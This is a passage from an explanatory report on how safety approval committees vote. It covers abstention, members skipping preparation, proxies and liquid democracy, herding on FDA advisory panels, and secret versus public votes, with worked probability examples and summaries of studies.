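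Members with some knowledge face a closer choice. Let *p* be the accuracy of the seven informed members and *q* the accuracy of the other two. The two can change the result only if the seven split four to three. They then correct a wrong majority if both are right, and overturn a correct one if both are wrong. A correct four-to-three majority is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely as a wrong one, so their votes help if

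(*q*/(1 − *q*))² > *p*/(1 − *p*)

If seven informed members are each right 70% of the time, the other two members should vote only if each is right more than 60.4% of the time. This threshold is the same for any odd number of informed members.

Abstaining leaves the decision to the other members only if the committee measures approval as a share of votes cast. Under the other counting bases, an abstention works as a no vote. The table shows the effect when two of the nine members are uninformed, with the same harms and prior odds as before.

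| What the two uninformed members do | False approvals | False rejections | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote at random, six yes votes required | 4.7% | 37.6% | 0.42 |
| Abstain, six yes votes required | 0.4% | 67.1% | 0.35 |
| Abstain, two thirds of votes cast required | 2.9% | 35.3% | 0.32 |
| Study the case and reach 70% accuracy, six yes votes required | 2.5% | 27.0% | 0.26 |

Abstaining is better than guessing, whether a committee measures its threshold against votes cast or against full membership. It works best with votes cast, so a committee that uses full membership to prevent boycotts, as suggested in the section on quorums, loses part of the benefit of abstention.

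The argument for abstaining also assumes that all members want the same thing. Turner and Weninger summarise the 1996 result as showing that only people without a strong preference for one outcome abstain. Members who always favour approval will vote even if they have read nothing, so allowing abstention may remove neutral votes and leave partisan ones.

An uninformed member can sometimes help by cancelling out a partisan vote. Suppose that five of the nine members are right 70% of the time, two always vote yes and two are uninformed, and that the committee decides by a majority of votes cast. If the uninformed members abstain, the committee approves 47.2% of unsafe systems and rejects 3.1% of safe ones. If they vote no, they cancel the two automatic yes votes, so the five informed members decide the outcome and both error rates are 16.3%. The uninformed members can do this without knowing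 anything about the reactor, provided they know their colleagues well enough to tell that two will always vote yes.

### Compulsory voting and smaller groups

Whether a committee should forbid abstention depends on why its members disagree. If they want different things, compulsory voting ensures that the result reflects what most of them want. If they want the same thing but some are better informed, compulsory voting adds uninformed votes to the count.

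Shareholder votes are an example of disagreement about aims. *Free riders and Underdogs* models shareholders who each prefer one of two options and find voting costly. Members of the larger side may not vote because they expect their side to win without them. The chance that this produces an unrepresentative result peaks at 35%, when the cost of voting is moderate. In this setting, a duty to vote would prevent the error, but everyone would bear the cost of voting.

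Safety committees often disagree because some members know more about the question. Suppose that five members are specialists who are right 80% of the time, and the other four are right 55% of the time. If all nine have to vote, a simple majority is right 89.6% of the time. If only the specialists vote, it is right 94.2% of the time. This is because, under the log-odds weights described earlier, a specialist should have a weight of 1.39 and each of the others 0.20. The four others together weigh 0.80, less than a single specialist, so their votes should never change the result.

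A small group is better than the full committee only if its members are more accurate than the rest. If the apparent specialists have just been lucky and all nine members are right 70% of the time, reducing the group to five lowers its accuracy from 90.1% to 83.7%. A short record is not enough to tell skill from luck. After ten decisions with known outcomes, a member who is right 55% of the time has a 16% chance of matching or beating the record of one who is right 80% of the time.

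Letting members abstain avoids this problem if they know the limits of their own knowledge, because each can decide case by case whether to vote. A seismologist might vote on a reactor's foundations and abstain on its software. But a member who is confident and wrong will still vote, and a member with good judgment who lacks confidence may abstain.

### Why members may not study the papers

Members' accuracy, which has been treated as fixed so far, depends partly on how much they prepare. Preparation takes a member's own time, but everyone benefits from a better decision. Members therefore have a reason to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding.

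Suppose a member who studies the papers is right 70% of the time, and one who doesn't is right 50% of the time. Under simple majority rule, one member's study changes the result only if the others are evenly split. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points one member's study adds to the committee's accuracy if everyone else has studied too.

| Members | Accuracy if all study | Gain from one member's study |
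|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 20.0 points |
| 3 | 78.4% | 8.4 points |
| 5 | 83.7% | 5.3 points |
| 7 | 87.4% | 3.7 points |
| 9 | 90.1% | 2.7 points |
| 15 | 95.0% | 1.2 points |

A larger committee could make better decisions, but its members have less reason to do the work. Suppose studying the papers takes four hours and each member would give 100 hours to turn a wrong decision into a right one. Studying is then worthwhile for a member only if it adds at least four percentage points to the committee's chance of being right. If the unprepared members of a nine-member committee abstain and a coin toss settles ties, no more than five members will study, and the committee will be right 83.7% of the time at best.

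If the other four members also studied, accuracy would rise by 6.4 points. That would be worth about 58 hours to the nine members together and would take only 16 hours of work. None of the four does the extra work, because increasing the number who study from five to six would not improve the decision.

The number who study could also be lower than five. If only three members study, a fourth cannot improve the decision by studying unless a fifth does too, so the committee may stay at three and be right 78.4% of the time. It may even leave all the studying to one member and be right only 70% of the time.

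If voting is compulsory and the unprepared members vote at random, the count is less predictable, so one more informed vote is more useful. Six members then find it worthwhile to study, but the other three still vote at random, and the committee is right 80.4% of the time. This is worse than allowing abstention if five members would study when abstention is allowed, but better if only three or one would.

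### Smaller committees, stricter rules and payments

A smaller committee is one possible remedy for free riding. *Appointed Learning for the Common Good* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, 2020) models members who choose how much effort to put into learning which of two options is right. If everyone affected by the decision shares the cost of learning equally, a single member is best when that cost rises no faster than the square of the amount by which accuracy exceeds 50%, and several members are better when it rises faster.

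Dividing the work among several people saves a lot of effort only if the last few points of accuracy take a great deal of effort to gain. The effort that would make one member right 60% of the time could instead be divided equally among several members who decide by majority.

| Members sharing the effort | Accuracy if cost rises with the square | Accuracy if cost rises with the cube |
|---|---|---|
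| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 58.6% | 60.3% |
| 9 | 58.2% | 61.7% |

In safety reviews the effort required probably does rise steeply, since finding a rare fault can take far more work than reading a summary, and that would favour having more than one member. The model also assumes that all members want the same thing and do not talk to each other. A committee of one has no protection against a member who is biased or mistaken about their own accuracy.

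According to Gersbach and colleagues, the economist Nicola Persico showed in 2004 that the best voting threshold depends on how well informed the members are. It is generally higher than a simple majority but lower than unanimity.

A poorly chosen threshold also discourages study, because members who consider when their vote would change the outcome may vote the same way whatever the papers show. If a false approval is ten times as bad as a false rejection and the other eight members vote sincerely, the ninth should always vote no under simple majority rule and always vote yes under unanimity. Under either rule, the ninth member has no reason to read the papers. With a threshold of six votes, the ninth member's study of the papers lowers the average harm by about 0.02 per proposal.

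A committee can also discourage free riding by demanding stronger evidence than its members would otherwise want. Li and Suen consider a committee whose members all lean towards approval. If it needs strong evidence to approve, members must gather that evidence to get the result they want. However, the committee must then sometimes reject a proposal that its evidence supports, which will tempt members to relax the rule. The rule therefore works only if they cannot change it after seeing the evidence.

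Another option is to choose members with different preferences. Li and Suen report an argument by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole that two opposing advocates are cheaper to motivate than one person who must look for evidence on both sides. An advocate on either side who finds nothing is likely to lose. But advocates also have a reason to hide evidence that hurts their case and, as Turner and Weninger note, may make claims without any information. A committee with opposing members may therefore gather more evidence, but its members may share less of what they find.

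The committee could also pay members to prepare, but it usually cannot see how hard they have worked. Gersbach and colleagues therefore propose payments that depend on the margin of the vote, for committees of at least three members. If every member can find the right answer with enough effort, those who do the work will all vote the same way, so a split vote means that somebody did not. Suitable payments then lead every member to learn the answer. If no amount of effort can bring certainty, the chance of a right decision still approaches 100% as the population that finances the payments grows.

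A payment that rewards agreement could be dangerous in a safety committee. Gersbach and colleagues assume that members vote according to the information they have, but members could agree to vote yes every time and collect the money without reading anything. A member who had found a fault that the others missed would also lose money by voting no, and so would their colleagues. An attendance fee avoids this problem because it is the same whichever way a member votes, but it rewards members only for attending.

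A committee can avoid payments by giving its members different duties. Osborne, Stewart and Rosenthal study groups such as hiring panels, whose members reach different conclusions about the same candidate. Payments between members can achieve the best average result, but a rule that treats members differently can come close without them. In the nine-member example, the chair could name five members to study each proposal and ask the other four to abstain. Each of the five would know that neglecting the papers would lower the committee's accuracy by 5.3 points, and the committee would no longer risk having only one or three members study the proposal.

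## Proxies, alternates and delegated votes

A committee's rules may let a member who cannot attend have someone else cast their vote, or send it in before the meeting. These arrangements maintain the number of votes, but fewer people may have judged the proposal.

### Four kinds of substitute vote

| Substitute | Whose judgement enters the tally | Can it respond to the discussion? | Does it count towards the quorum? |
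|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed proxy | The absent member's | No, unless the instructions allow for it | Only if the rules say so |
| Proxy free to decide | The proxy's | Yes | Only if the rules say so |
| Alternate | The alternate's | Yes | Normally, in the member's place |
| Written vote sent in advance | The absent member's | No | Only if the rules say so |

A proxy who is free to choose how to vote is often another member of the committee, who then casts two votes based on one judgement. An alternate adds a separate judgement, but a committee may limit how many alternates can vote, as review committees at US nuclear plants do.

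If proxies count towards the quorum, one person with four proxies can meet a quorum of five alone. Shareholder meetings count proxies this way. *Shareholder Voting* explains that under the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for US state company laws, the quorum is normally a majority of the shares entitled to vote. It adds that shares represented by proxy count as present for the rest of the meeting, so a shareholder cannot break the quorum by walking out. These rules prevent boycotts, but a quorum that includes proxies does not guarantee that several people discuss the decision.

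Instructed proxies and advance votes have the opposite weakness, because they cannot reflect anything that comes up at the meeting. Imagine that a nine-member committee needs six yes votes, and a misleading test report leads three absent members to vote yes in advance on an unsafe system. At the meeting, an engineer explains the mistake, and each of the six people present then judges the system correctly with probability 0.7. Only three of them need to vote yes for the system to be approved, which happens 25.6% of the time. If all nine had heard the engineer, the committee would have approved it 2.5% of the time. The committee could avoid this by cancelling advance votes whenever new evidence appears.

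An advance vote is usually better than none when nothing new comes up at the meeting. If missing the discussion lowers the three absent members' accuracy from 70% to 60%, a simple majority of all nine is right 85.6% of the time, compared with 83.7% when only the other six vote and a coin toss settles ties. The three votes improve the decision as long as each is right more than about 56% of the time.

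### When the chair holds the proxies

Free proxies can make a committee less accurate than leaving the absent members' votes uncast. When all nine members vote, a simple majority is right 90.1% of the time. If three are absent, at least four of the other six are right 74.4% of the time, and the six split evenly 18.5% of the time. A coin toss decides half of those ties correctly, which brings the total to 74.4% + 9.3%, or 83.7%.

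If the three absent members give free proxies to the chair, the chair has four of the nine votes and needs the support of only one other person. When the chair is right, the committee goes wrong only if all five others are wrong. When the chair is wrong, the committee is right only if all five others are right. The probability of a correct decision is therefore

0.7 × (1 − 0.3^5) + 0.3 × 0.7^5 = 0.6983 + 0.0504 = 74.9%

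This is less accurate than a committee of three, which is right 78.4% of the time. If a fourth member gave the chair a proxy, the chair would have five votes and decide alone, and would be right 70% of the time.

Concentrating the votes causes the loss, as the next table shows. In every row, three members are absent and a coin toss breaks ties.

| Use of the three absent members' votes | Accuracy |
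|---|---|
| Nobody casts them | 83.7% |
| The chair casts one | 83.7% |
| The chair casts two | 79.3% |
| The chair casts three | 74.9% |
| Three different members cast one each | 83.7% |

A single proxy held by the chair only breaks ties, and does so no better than a coin toss. Giving each proxy to a different member does no harm, but it doesn't help the committee either, because it adds no new judgement to the vote.

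A committee that requires six yes votes from its full membership has more reason to allow proxies, because each uncast vote has the same effect as a no, but proxies can also do more harm there. The table below again assumes that half of all proposals are safe and that a false approval is ten times as harmful as a false rejection.

| Three members absent, six yes votes required | False approvals | False rejections | Average harm |
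|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed proxies, as accurate as members present | 2.5% | 27.0% | 0.26 |
| Nobody casts the absent members' votes | 0.07% | 88.2% | 0.44 |
| Three members cast one free proxy each | 6.8% | 31.1% | 0.49 |
| The chair casts all three free proxies | 14.2% | 32.2% | 0.87 |

A chair who holds three proxies and can vote them freely needs only two more yes votes to approve a proposal, though the rule still nominally requires six. False rejections fall from 88.2% to 32.2%, but false approvals rise about 200-fold. Under these assumptions, the committee would do better to leave the proxy votes uncast, and better still to postpone the meeting.

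Free proxies can help if they go to a better-informed member. If the chair is right 90% of the time and the other eight members 70%, and three of those eight are absent, a simple majority of the six who attend is right 88.1% of the time. Giving the chair all three proxies raises this to 91.5%, and giving the chair only one raises it to 92.5%. One is better because the chair's vote should count about 2.6 times as much as another member's, and three proxies would give the chair four votes. With all nine members present, a simple majority would be right 92.8% of the time. Giving the chair all three proxies is better than giving none only if the chair is right more than 84.5% of the time.

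### Delegation among many voters

The same trade-off appears on a larger scale in liquid democracy, where everyone may either vote or pass their vote to someone else, who may pass it on again. *Liquid Democracy*, by Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, examines whether delegation reliably improves a yes-or-no decision that has a right answer. In its model, people delegate only to acquaintances who are more likely to be right than they are. This assumption favours delegation, since real voters can misjudge who knows more.

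Kahng and colleagues set two tests for a method of delegation. The first, "positive gain", is that the method improves on direct voting by at least some fixed amount in some electorates of every sufficiently large size. The second, "do no harm", is that any loss compared with direct voting shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, regardless of who knows whom. They prove that no method can pass both if voters choose delegates by looking only at their own acquaintances.

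In one of their examples, one person at the centre of a network is right 80% of the time, and everyone else is right two thirds of the time and knows only that person. If they all delegate to the centre, the group is right 80% of the time, whatever its size. If they vote directly, the group's accuracy is 87.8% with nine voters and approaches 100% as the group grows. Direct voting does better because it combines many judgements, while delegation leaves the group relying on one, even though that one is better than each delegating voter's own.

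A central authority can avoid this problem by limiting how many votes one person may hold. Kahng and colleagues designed a method with such a cap and proved that it passes both tests under mild assumptions about the voters' accuracy. A central authority is hard to set up among millions of voters, but in a committee of nine, the secretary can see all the proxies before the vote and could refuse to let anyone hold more than one.

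*Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021) identifies conditions under which delegation does no harm even without such a cap. The largest number of votes that any one person holds must grow more slowly than the electorate, and delegation must raise the average accuracy behind each vote by more than a negligible amount. Both conditions concern very large electorates, so they provide little assurance that delegation is safe in a committee where one person can hold four of nine votes.

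Delegated votes have become concentrated in practice. Kahng and colleagues cite a *Der Spiegel* report on the German Pirate Party, which used liquid democracy for internal decisions. One member, a linguistics professor, received so many delegated votes that his vote "was like a decree". The paper also cites research finding that people with many votes generally used them reasonably. This eases concern about abuse of power, but a well-meaning chair with four votes still causes the loss of accuracy calculated above.

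Delegates may also want something different from the people they represent. *On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (2018) models voters who are unsure which option suits them and may choose a delegate with different interests. In this model, even if everyone delegates rationally, the average chance that a person's vote matches their own interests can be as much as 50 percentage points higher or lower than under direct voting.

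### Do people delegate too much?

Whether delegation helps also depends on how often people use it. Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, prove that in a group with known experts and at least two other members, some delegation can always improve on having everyone vote. Their proof assumes that everyone wants the right answer, that members' errors are independent, and that some members may know almost nothing. But only the least informed should delegate. In a group with one expert who is right 70% of the time and four others who are each right between 50% and 70% of the time, a non-expert should delegate only if their accuracy is below 54.3%.

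The table of predictions shows that the possible gains are small. Its last two columns assume that members delegate or abstain in the best way theory allows.

| Group | Everyone votes | Delegation allowed | Abstention allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 members, 1 expert | 71.7% | 73.1% | 72.4% |
| 15 members, 3 experts | 83.2% | 84.3% | 84.9% |

To get these results, about 22% of non-experts should delegate in the smaller group and 16% in the larger one. If abstention is allowed instead, 40% should abstain in either group. If all four non-experts in the smaller group delegate, the group is right only 70% of the time, which is worse than if everyone votes.

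Mooers and colleagues tested these predictions with 300 participants, who had to guess which of two boxes held a prize. In each round, the computer gave everybody a hint and the probability that it was correct. Non-experts could vote or, depending on the session, delegate to an expert or abstain. They abstained about as often as they should have, but delegated between two and three and a half times too often. In groups of five, even participants whose hints were at least 65% reliable delegated 37% of the time, although the expert's hint was only 70% reliable.

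The rules mostly led to the same decision, so the differences between the groups' actual results were not statistically significant. Mooers and colleagues therefore used the participants' choices to simulate the experiment 100,000 times and compared the rules in cases where they led to different decisions. In groups of five, voting by everyone beat delegation in 70% of the simulations but beat abstention in only 44%. In groups of 15, the figures were 67% and 31%. The 70% figure is less firm than it seems because it is the average of two versions of the experiment, one with a figure of 85% and the other 55%.

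In a second experiment, 550 people recruited online watched 300 dots move for one second and judged whether some of them were drifting left or right. The experts were those who had recently scored in the top fifth. Participants did not know exactly how accurate they or the experts were, which is closer to a committee member's position. In groups of five and 15, experts were right 63% of the time and non-experts 58%, but participants believed the experts were right 71% of the time.

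People again delegated much more often than they abstained, and decisions were most accurate when everyone voted. In the simulations, having everyone vote beat delegation 87% of the time in groups of five, 97% in groups of 15 and 95% in a group of 125. Abstention came much closer to the accuracy of having everyone vote.

Mooers and colleagues suggest that people deciding whether to delegate compare themselves only with the expert and forget that others may be delegating too. Somebody who is right 55% of the time can reasonably prefer an expert's judgement to their own, but if everyone delegates for this reason, the expert decides alone. People deciding whether to abstain pay more attention to the rest of the group, because they have to think about who will vote instead.

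Committee members, unlike the participants in these experiments, can talk to each other and may know better whom to trust. But the experimenters identified the real experts for the participants. In theory, only the least informed members should choose to delegate, but illness and travel also keep well-informed members away, and a proxy from one of them can deprive the committee of a good judgement.

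### Representatives on Taiwanese boards

Taiwan allows company directors to send another director or a shareholder to a board meeting in their place. The representative counts towards the quorum, which is half the board. Listed companies must report how often each director attends in person and by representative, so researchers can study the two separately.

Chou and colleagues studied these reports for almost all non-financial companies on the Taiwan Stock Exchange in 2006 and 2007. On average, directors attended 77.6% of meetings themselves and sent representatives to another 8.2%. Directors sent representatives more often if they belonged to a controlling family, were outsiders with business ties to the company, or sat on several boards.

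A company whose directors attended ten percentage points more of their meetings in person had a return on assets about half a percentage point higher the next year. If representatives attended ten points more of the meetings in the directors' place, the return was about 0.7 points lower. These differences are substantial, since the average return was 4.8%. Chou and colleagues suggest that representatives may be less qualified than the directors they replace and have less reason to work hard.

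A company's past return did not significantly predict whether its directors attended, which gives no sign that poor results cause poor attendance. The negative link between attendance by representatives and performance is less robust than the positive link for attendance in person. It was not statistically significant when Chou and colleagues examined particular kinds of director within family-controlled or widely owned companies. Among other measures of performance, it was significant for earnings per share but not for sales growth or the ratio of sales to assets.

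The study also doesn't establish whether sending a representative is worse than sending no one. Chou and colleagues estimated the effects of personal attendance and of representatives separately, because companies with more of one tend to have less of the other. The lower return associated with representatives may therefore partly reflect the absence of directors who would otherwise have come themselves. Comparing representatives with unfilled seats would be more useful to a committee deciding whether to allow substitutes for members who truly cannot attend.

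### Why shareholders may use proxies and directors may not

US company law is generally stricter with directors than Taiwan's. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, directors cannot hand their duties to anyone else, even a fellow director. According to an article in the National Law Review, directors' duty of care to the company requires them to attend meetings and base their votes on adequate information. In *Lippman*, the Delaware Chancery Court held that letting a proxy vote in a director's place would breach that duty.

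California's company law does not expressly forbid proxies for directors, but a second National Law Review article argues that they would conflict with a director's duty to make reasonable inquiry. A director who sends a proxy misses the information presented at the meeting and the other directors' views. The law also defines a board decision as one made by a majority of the directors present, so a proxy vote would presumably not count. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online posts, bans proxies.

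Boards delegate a great deal to managers, but *Directors Cannot Vote By Proxy at Board Meetings* distinguishes this from proxy voting because a company's officers owe it the same duties as its directors, while a proxy appointed by one director may not. Shareholders also elected particular people to the board, and would lose the benefit of that choice if a director could send somebody else.

Shareholders, by contrast, can normally vote their shares in their own interest, and few of them attend the meetings of large companies. Open Casebook describes a proxy as a power of attorney to vote a shareholder's shares. The board sends shareholders a form on which they can choose between the options, so many shareholder proxies are instructed. Shareholders can usually revoke a proxy. According to FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 212. Voting rights of stockholders*, a proxy is irrevocable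 only if it is expressly made irrevocable and its holder has a sufficient legal interest, for example in the shares themselves.

Much like directors, members of an approval committee are chosen for their judgement and are supposed to use it on behalf of others after hearing the evidence. The legal argument is strongest against free proxies, which replace that judgement with another person's.

The US House of Representatives used instructed proxies during the COVID-19 pandemic, from May 2020 until the end of 2022. One member could cast votes for up to ten others, but needed exact instructions from each. Absent members who voted by proxy counted towards the quorum. Casting these votes gave a member no extra influence over the result, because the absent members had already decided how to vote.

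The House's experience shows that a large body can keep voting by instructed proxy for more than two years, but it offers little evidence about the accuracy of decisions. Most votes in a legislature depend on what members and their parties want. An accident can reveal that a committee approved a technology wrongly, but no comparable test shows whether a law was correct. Members also chose when to use a proxy, so differences between those who attended and those who did not may not be effects of the rule.

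### AI stand-ins

Researchers have begun to build AI systems that attend meetings for absent people. *I Can't Join, But I Will Send My Agent* (2025) describes a stand-in that listens to a meeting and answers in the absent person's style. It combines a language model, which generates text, with software that converts speech to text and back. The paper warns that such models often lack information about the person's intentions, history or organisation, and may behave inconsistently over time.

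A stand-in also has to decide when to speak. *Speak for Me* (2026) tested AI delegates on meeting records and found that the existing designs used for comparison stayed silent at 51.4% of the moments when the absent person could properly have spoken. The paper proposes a system that tracks the topic, decisions, open questions and each participant's position. On a safety committee, a delegate that fails to raise an objection could do more harm than one that speaks awkwardly.

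Both systems take part in discussions but do not vote. If a committee let them vote, it would have to decide whether they were instructed proxies or free ones. Several members might also send stand-ins that run on the same model. Three such stand-ins that always agreed would act as one voter with three votes. If the stand-ins and the six members present were each right 70% of the time, a simple majority would be right 81.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% if the three seats stayed empty.

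## Voting order, secrecy, recorded dissent and overrides

Even when every member attends in person and the evidence and voting threshold stay the same, the result can depend on how the committee takes the vote. Members who vote in turn hear the earlier votes and may be influenced by them. A vote on the record lets outsiders blame individual members later, so members may vote differently than they would in a secret ballot.

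### Herding in a committee of nine

Economists call it herding when people follow the choices of those before them instead of their own judgement. Suppose nine members vote aloud, one after another, on a system that is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Each member has a 70% chance of judging it correctly, wants their own vote to be right, and follows their own judgement if the evidence is evenly balanced.

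1. Member 1 judges the system safe and votes yes. The odds of safety are now 7/3.
2. Member 2 also judges it safe and votes yes, which raises the odds to (7/3)², or about 5.4.
3. Member 3 judges it unsafe, which brings the odds back down to 7/3. The system still has a 70% chance of being safe, so member 3 votes yes.
4. Member 4 knows that member 3 would have voted yes either way and learns nothing from that vote. Member 4 is therefore in the same position as member 3 and also votes yes, as do all the others.

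If the first two members vote yes, the system gets nine yes votes even if members 3 to 9 all judge it unsafe. If the first two disagree, their votes cancel out and member 3 is in the same position as the first voter. A herd begins once one side leads by two votes.

The table compares voting in turn with voting at once.

| Yes votes required | False approvals, at once | False approvals, in turn | False rejections, at once | False rejections, in turn |
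|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.9% | 16.0% | 9.9% | 16.0% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 15.0% | 27.0% | 18.1% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 14.4% | 53.7% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 0.04% | 12.8% | 80.4% | 30.4% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 9.0% | 96.0% | 51.0% |

When members follow earlier votes, a higher threshold does little to prevent false approvals, because most of the extra yes votes reflect no new evidence. The votes are also unanimous 58% of the time, compared with 4% when members vote simultaneously.

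Members who care only about the committee's decision have less reason to herd. Under a simple majority, member 3's vote changes the result only if the other eight split four to four. If those eight vote on their own judgements, the evidence from their votes cancels out, and member 3 should vote no.

### The FDA's change of procedure

The FDA's advisory committees, which bring in outside experts to assess difficult drugs and devices, used to vote in turn. *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes how members gave their name, voted aloud and passed the microphone on. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew five years later, the chair called on a Dr Katona, who replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

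Around the beginning of August 2007, FDA advisory committees began voting simultaneously, at first mostly by raising hands and later with electronic buttons. FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) gives three reasons for the change. Early votes can create momentum, especially in front of a passionate audience. Comments during the vote can sway members who have not yet voted. They can also change how members understand the question, so members may not all be answering the same one.

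The guidance therefore recommends a full discussion before the vote and none during it. After the vote, somebody reads out each member's name and vote, and members may explain their reasons. Members used to share information and announce their verdicts in the same speech, and this procedure separates the two.

### How much did the experts herd?

*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) used this change to estimate how often panelists followed earlier votes. It covered 10,466 votes on 813 questions about new drugs, from meetings between 1996 and 2014. The votes were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in turn and on 29% when they voted at the same time.

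Unanimity does not prove herding, because members may agree that a drug is obviously good or bad. Newham and Midjord therefore built a model in which a member's vote depends on:

- how promising the drug looks to everyone at the outset
- the member's private judgement and how precise it is
- how much evidence the member requires before voting yes
- whether the member also takes earlier votes into account

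Members cannot follow earlier votes when they all vote at once, so the votes cast under the new procedure help to estimate everything in this list except herding. The order of yes and no votes under the old procedure then indicates how many members followed others. That order depended on the seating plan, which Newham and Midjord found was unrelated to traits such as education or regular membership.

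By one estimate, about half of the members took earlier votes into account, but only about 9% of votes cast one at a time changed as a result. Usually a member's own judgement agreed with the earlier votes or was strong enough to outweigh them. Temporary members were more open to influence than regular ones (55% compared with 38%). In simulations of a drug with even odds of being good, herding raised the share of unanimous votes from 9% to 25%, a rise similar to the difference in the real data.

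This is much milder than the herding in the nine-member example, where everyone takes earlier votes into account and all judgements are equally strong. Newham and Midjord still conclude that simultaneous voting makes better use of members' information, especially when it is imprecise. In their model, panelists follow earlier votes because they learn from them, but real panelists may also follow to avoid standing out. In *Sequential Voting, Deliberation, and Conformity*, Saab finds evidence of this motive in the same committees.

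### A change in the discussion

Part of the fall in unanimity may have come from the discussion before the vote. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examines transcripts of 563 FDA meetings held between 1999 and 2016. The idea is that members can stay quiet during the discussion if they will hear their colleagues' votes and reasons before voting, but have to ask questions during it if everyone votes at once.

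The researchers measured the breadth of each discussion using software that places words with similar meanings close together, then calculating how far apart the words in the transcript lay. Discussions were broader after the change. Members also put more of their questions to named colleagues and shared speaking time more equally. Adjusted for product type and committee make-up, the chance of a unanimous vote fell from 44.5% to 32.1%, and the broader discussion accounted for about half of that fall.

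The remaining half was not statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out herding. The finding complicates the 9% estimate because Newham and Midjord's model leaves out the discussion. If the new rule also changed what members learned before voting, some of the difference they attribute to herding may have another cause.

The drugs that these committees recommended also seem to have done better after the change. Manufacturers withdrew or discontinued, for safety or effectiveness reasons, six of the 70 drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved before the change, and five of the 145 after it. The FDA later added its most serious warning to 14 of the 43 drugs that it had first approved without one before the change, and to six of the 68 after it. Problems with newer drugs have had less time to appear. When the researchers adjusted for this, the fall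 in new warnings remained statistically significant but the fall in withdrawals did not.

All the committees changed their procedure at the same time, so the study had no comparison group. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules during this period. The researchers adjusted for members' financial ties, but other changes at the agency could still explain part of the improvement. They also could not count false rejections, because a drug that stays off the market has no safety record.

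Having members vote simultaneously does not remove the influence of whoever speaks first. According to a study reported by RAPS (2013), members who spoke later in FDA meetings were more likely to vote in the minority, even when everyone voted simultaneously. This does not fit simple herding, in which later members join the majority. One possible explanation is that early speakers influence most of the others, and the members who still disagree are those who speak later. A chair could vary the speaking order or collect written opinions before the discussion.

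### Public and secret votes

A secret ballot would also stop members from copying each other. The FDA rejected it so the public could connect each opinion with the expert who holds it. Urfalino and Costa found no sign that anyone, even the agency's critics, had seriously proposed one.

The critics had reason to want public votes. In February 2005, a committee narrowly supported keeping the painkiller Bextra on the market and letting Vioxx return. The *New York Times* then commissioned a study, which found that ten of the 32 members had ties to drug companies. If the ballot had been secret, no one could have checked how those ten voted.

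Secrecy is more useful when somebody can punish or reward members for their votes. Urfalino and Costa cite the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who generally favoured open voting but made an exception where it would put voters at the mercy of particular interests. A plant manager's subordinates could be in that position when they vote on whether the plant may restart. Secrecy protects them only if it is compulsory, because a manager can demand to see votes that members are allowed to reveal.

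### Experts who want to look competent

Publishing votes affects members who worry about their reputation. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2005) models a committee of two that decides whether to launch a project. Each member is either competent and always judges the project correctly, or incompetent and in effect guesses. Members don't know which they are. Outsiders see the decision but never learn whether the project was good.

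Suppose each member has a 40% chance of being competent. Each is then right 70% of the time, as in the other examples. Good and bad projects are equally common, but a bad one does more harm than a good one does good, so the committee should launch a project only if both members favour it.

Two competent members always agree. The chance that either one is competent rises to 48% if outsiders learn that they agreed, and falls to 29% if outsiders learn that they disagreed. Members therefore have a reason to hide their disagreements. Visser and Swank point out that only 8% of votes in the committee that sets US interest rates were dissents between 1966 and 1996, although its members argued in private.

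Reputation can also distort the decision. If outsiders see only the decision and expect a launch only when both members favour it, their estimate of the chance that each member is competent rises to 48% after a launch. It falls to 37% after a refusal, because the members may have disagreed. Two members who privately disagree can therefore look more competent by launching the project. Members who care most about their reputation have the strongest reason to exaggerate the project's benefits.

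Visser and Swank compare this with the American decision to back the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The intelligence officials who developed the plan presented it too favourably, and other advisers kept their doubts to themselves.

This bias towards launching depends on refusal being the normal choice. In a committee that normally approves, the same reasoning makes refusal more attractive. The bias also depends on outsiders never learning how the project turned out. A member who helps to approve a reactor that then fails will not look competent, however united the committee was. Members also have less reason to present a united front if they are specialists examining different parts of a proposal, since competent specialists can then disagree.

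### Experts who fear blame

*Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* (Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek, 2013) assumes that everyone finds out when an approval was a mistake. Its example is Posicor, a blood-pressure drug associated with more than 140 deaths. Newspapers later singled out the committee members who had voted to approve it.

In this model, members gain nothing and lose nothing if the committee rejects a proposal. If it approves a good one, every member gains *W*. If it approves a bad one, every member loses *C*, and those who voted yes also suffer blame, *K*. A member should vote yes if

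(probability that the vote is decisive and the proposal is good) × *W*

is greater than

(probability that the vote is decisive and the proposal is bad) × (*C* + *K*) + (probability that the proposal passes anyway and is bad) × *K*

In a large committee, one vote is rarely decisive, so the terms with *W* and *C* shrink. The last term does not shrink if all members can be wrong at once. Even a small *K* then outweighs the other terms, and members vote no to protect themselves. Midjord and colleagues prove that a very large committee rejects almost every proposal under any threshold short of unanimity, however small the blame.

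The earlier example, in which a flawed report makes every member judge 10% of unsafe systems safe, shows how fast this happens. Half of the systems are safe, *W* equals *C*, and the committee decides by simple majority. The table gives the highest level of blame at which a member who judges a system safe will still vote yes, if the others vote on their own judgements.

| Members | Highest *K*, as a share of *C* |
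|---|---|
| 3 | 76% |
| 9 | 38% |
| 25 | 8% |
| 101 | 0.006% |

Under unanimity, the last term in the calculation disappears because no proposal can pass without every member's vote. If a proposal passes, every member has voted yes and shares the blame. Midjord and colleagues show that, under this rule, members will share their information honestly before the vote and decide efficiently. Without discussion beforehand, members may still vote strategically, as described earlier.

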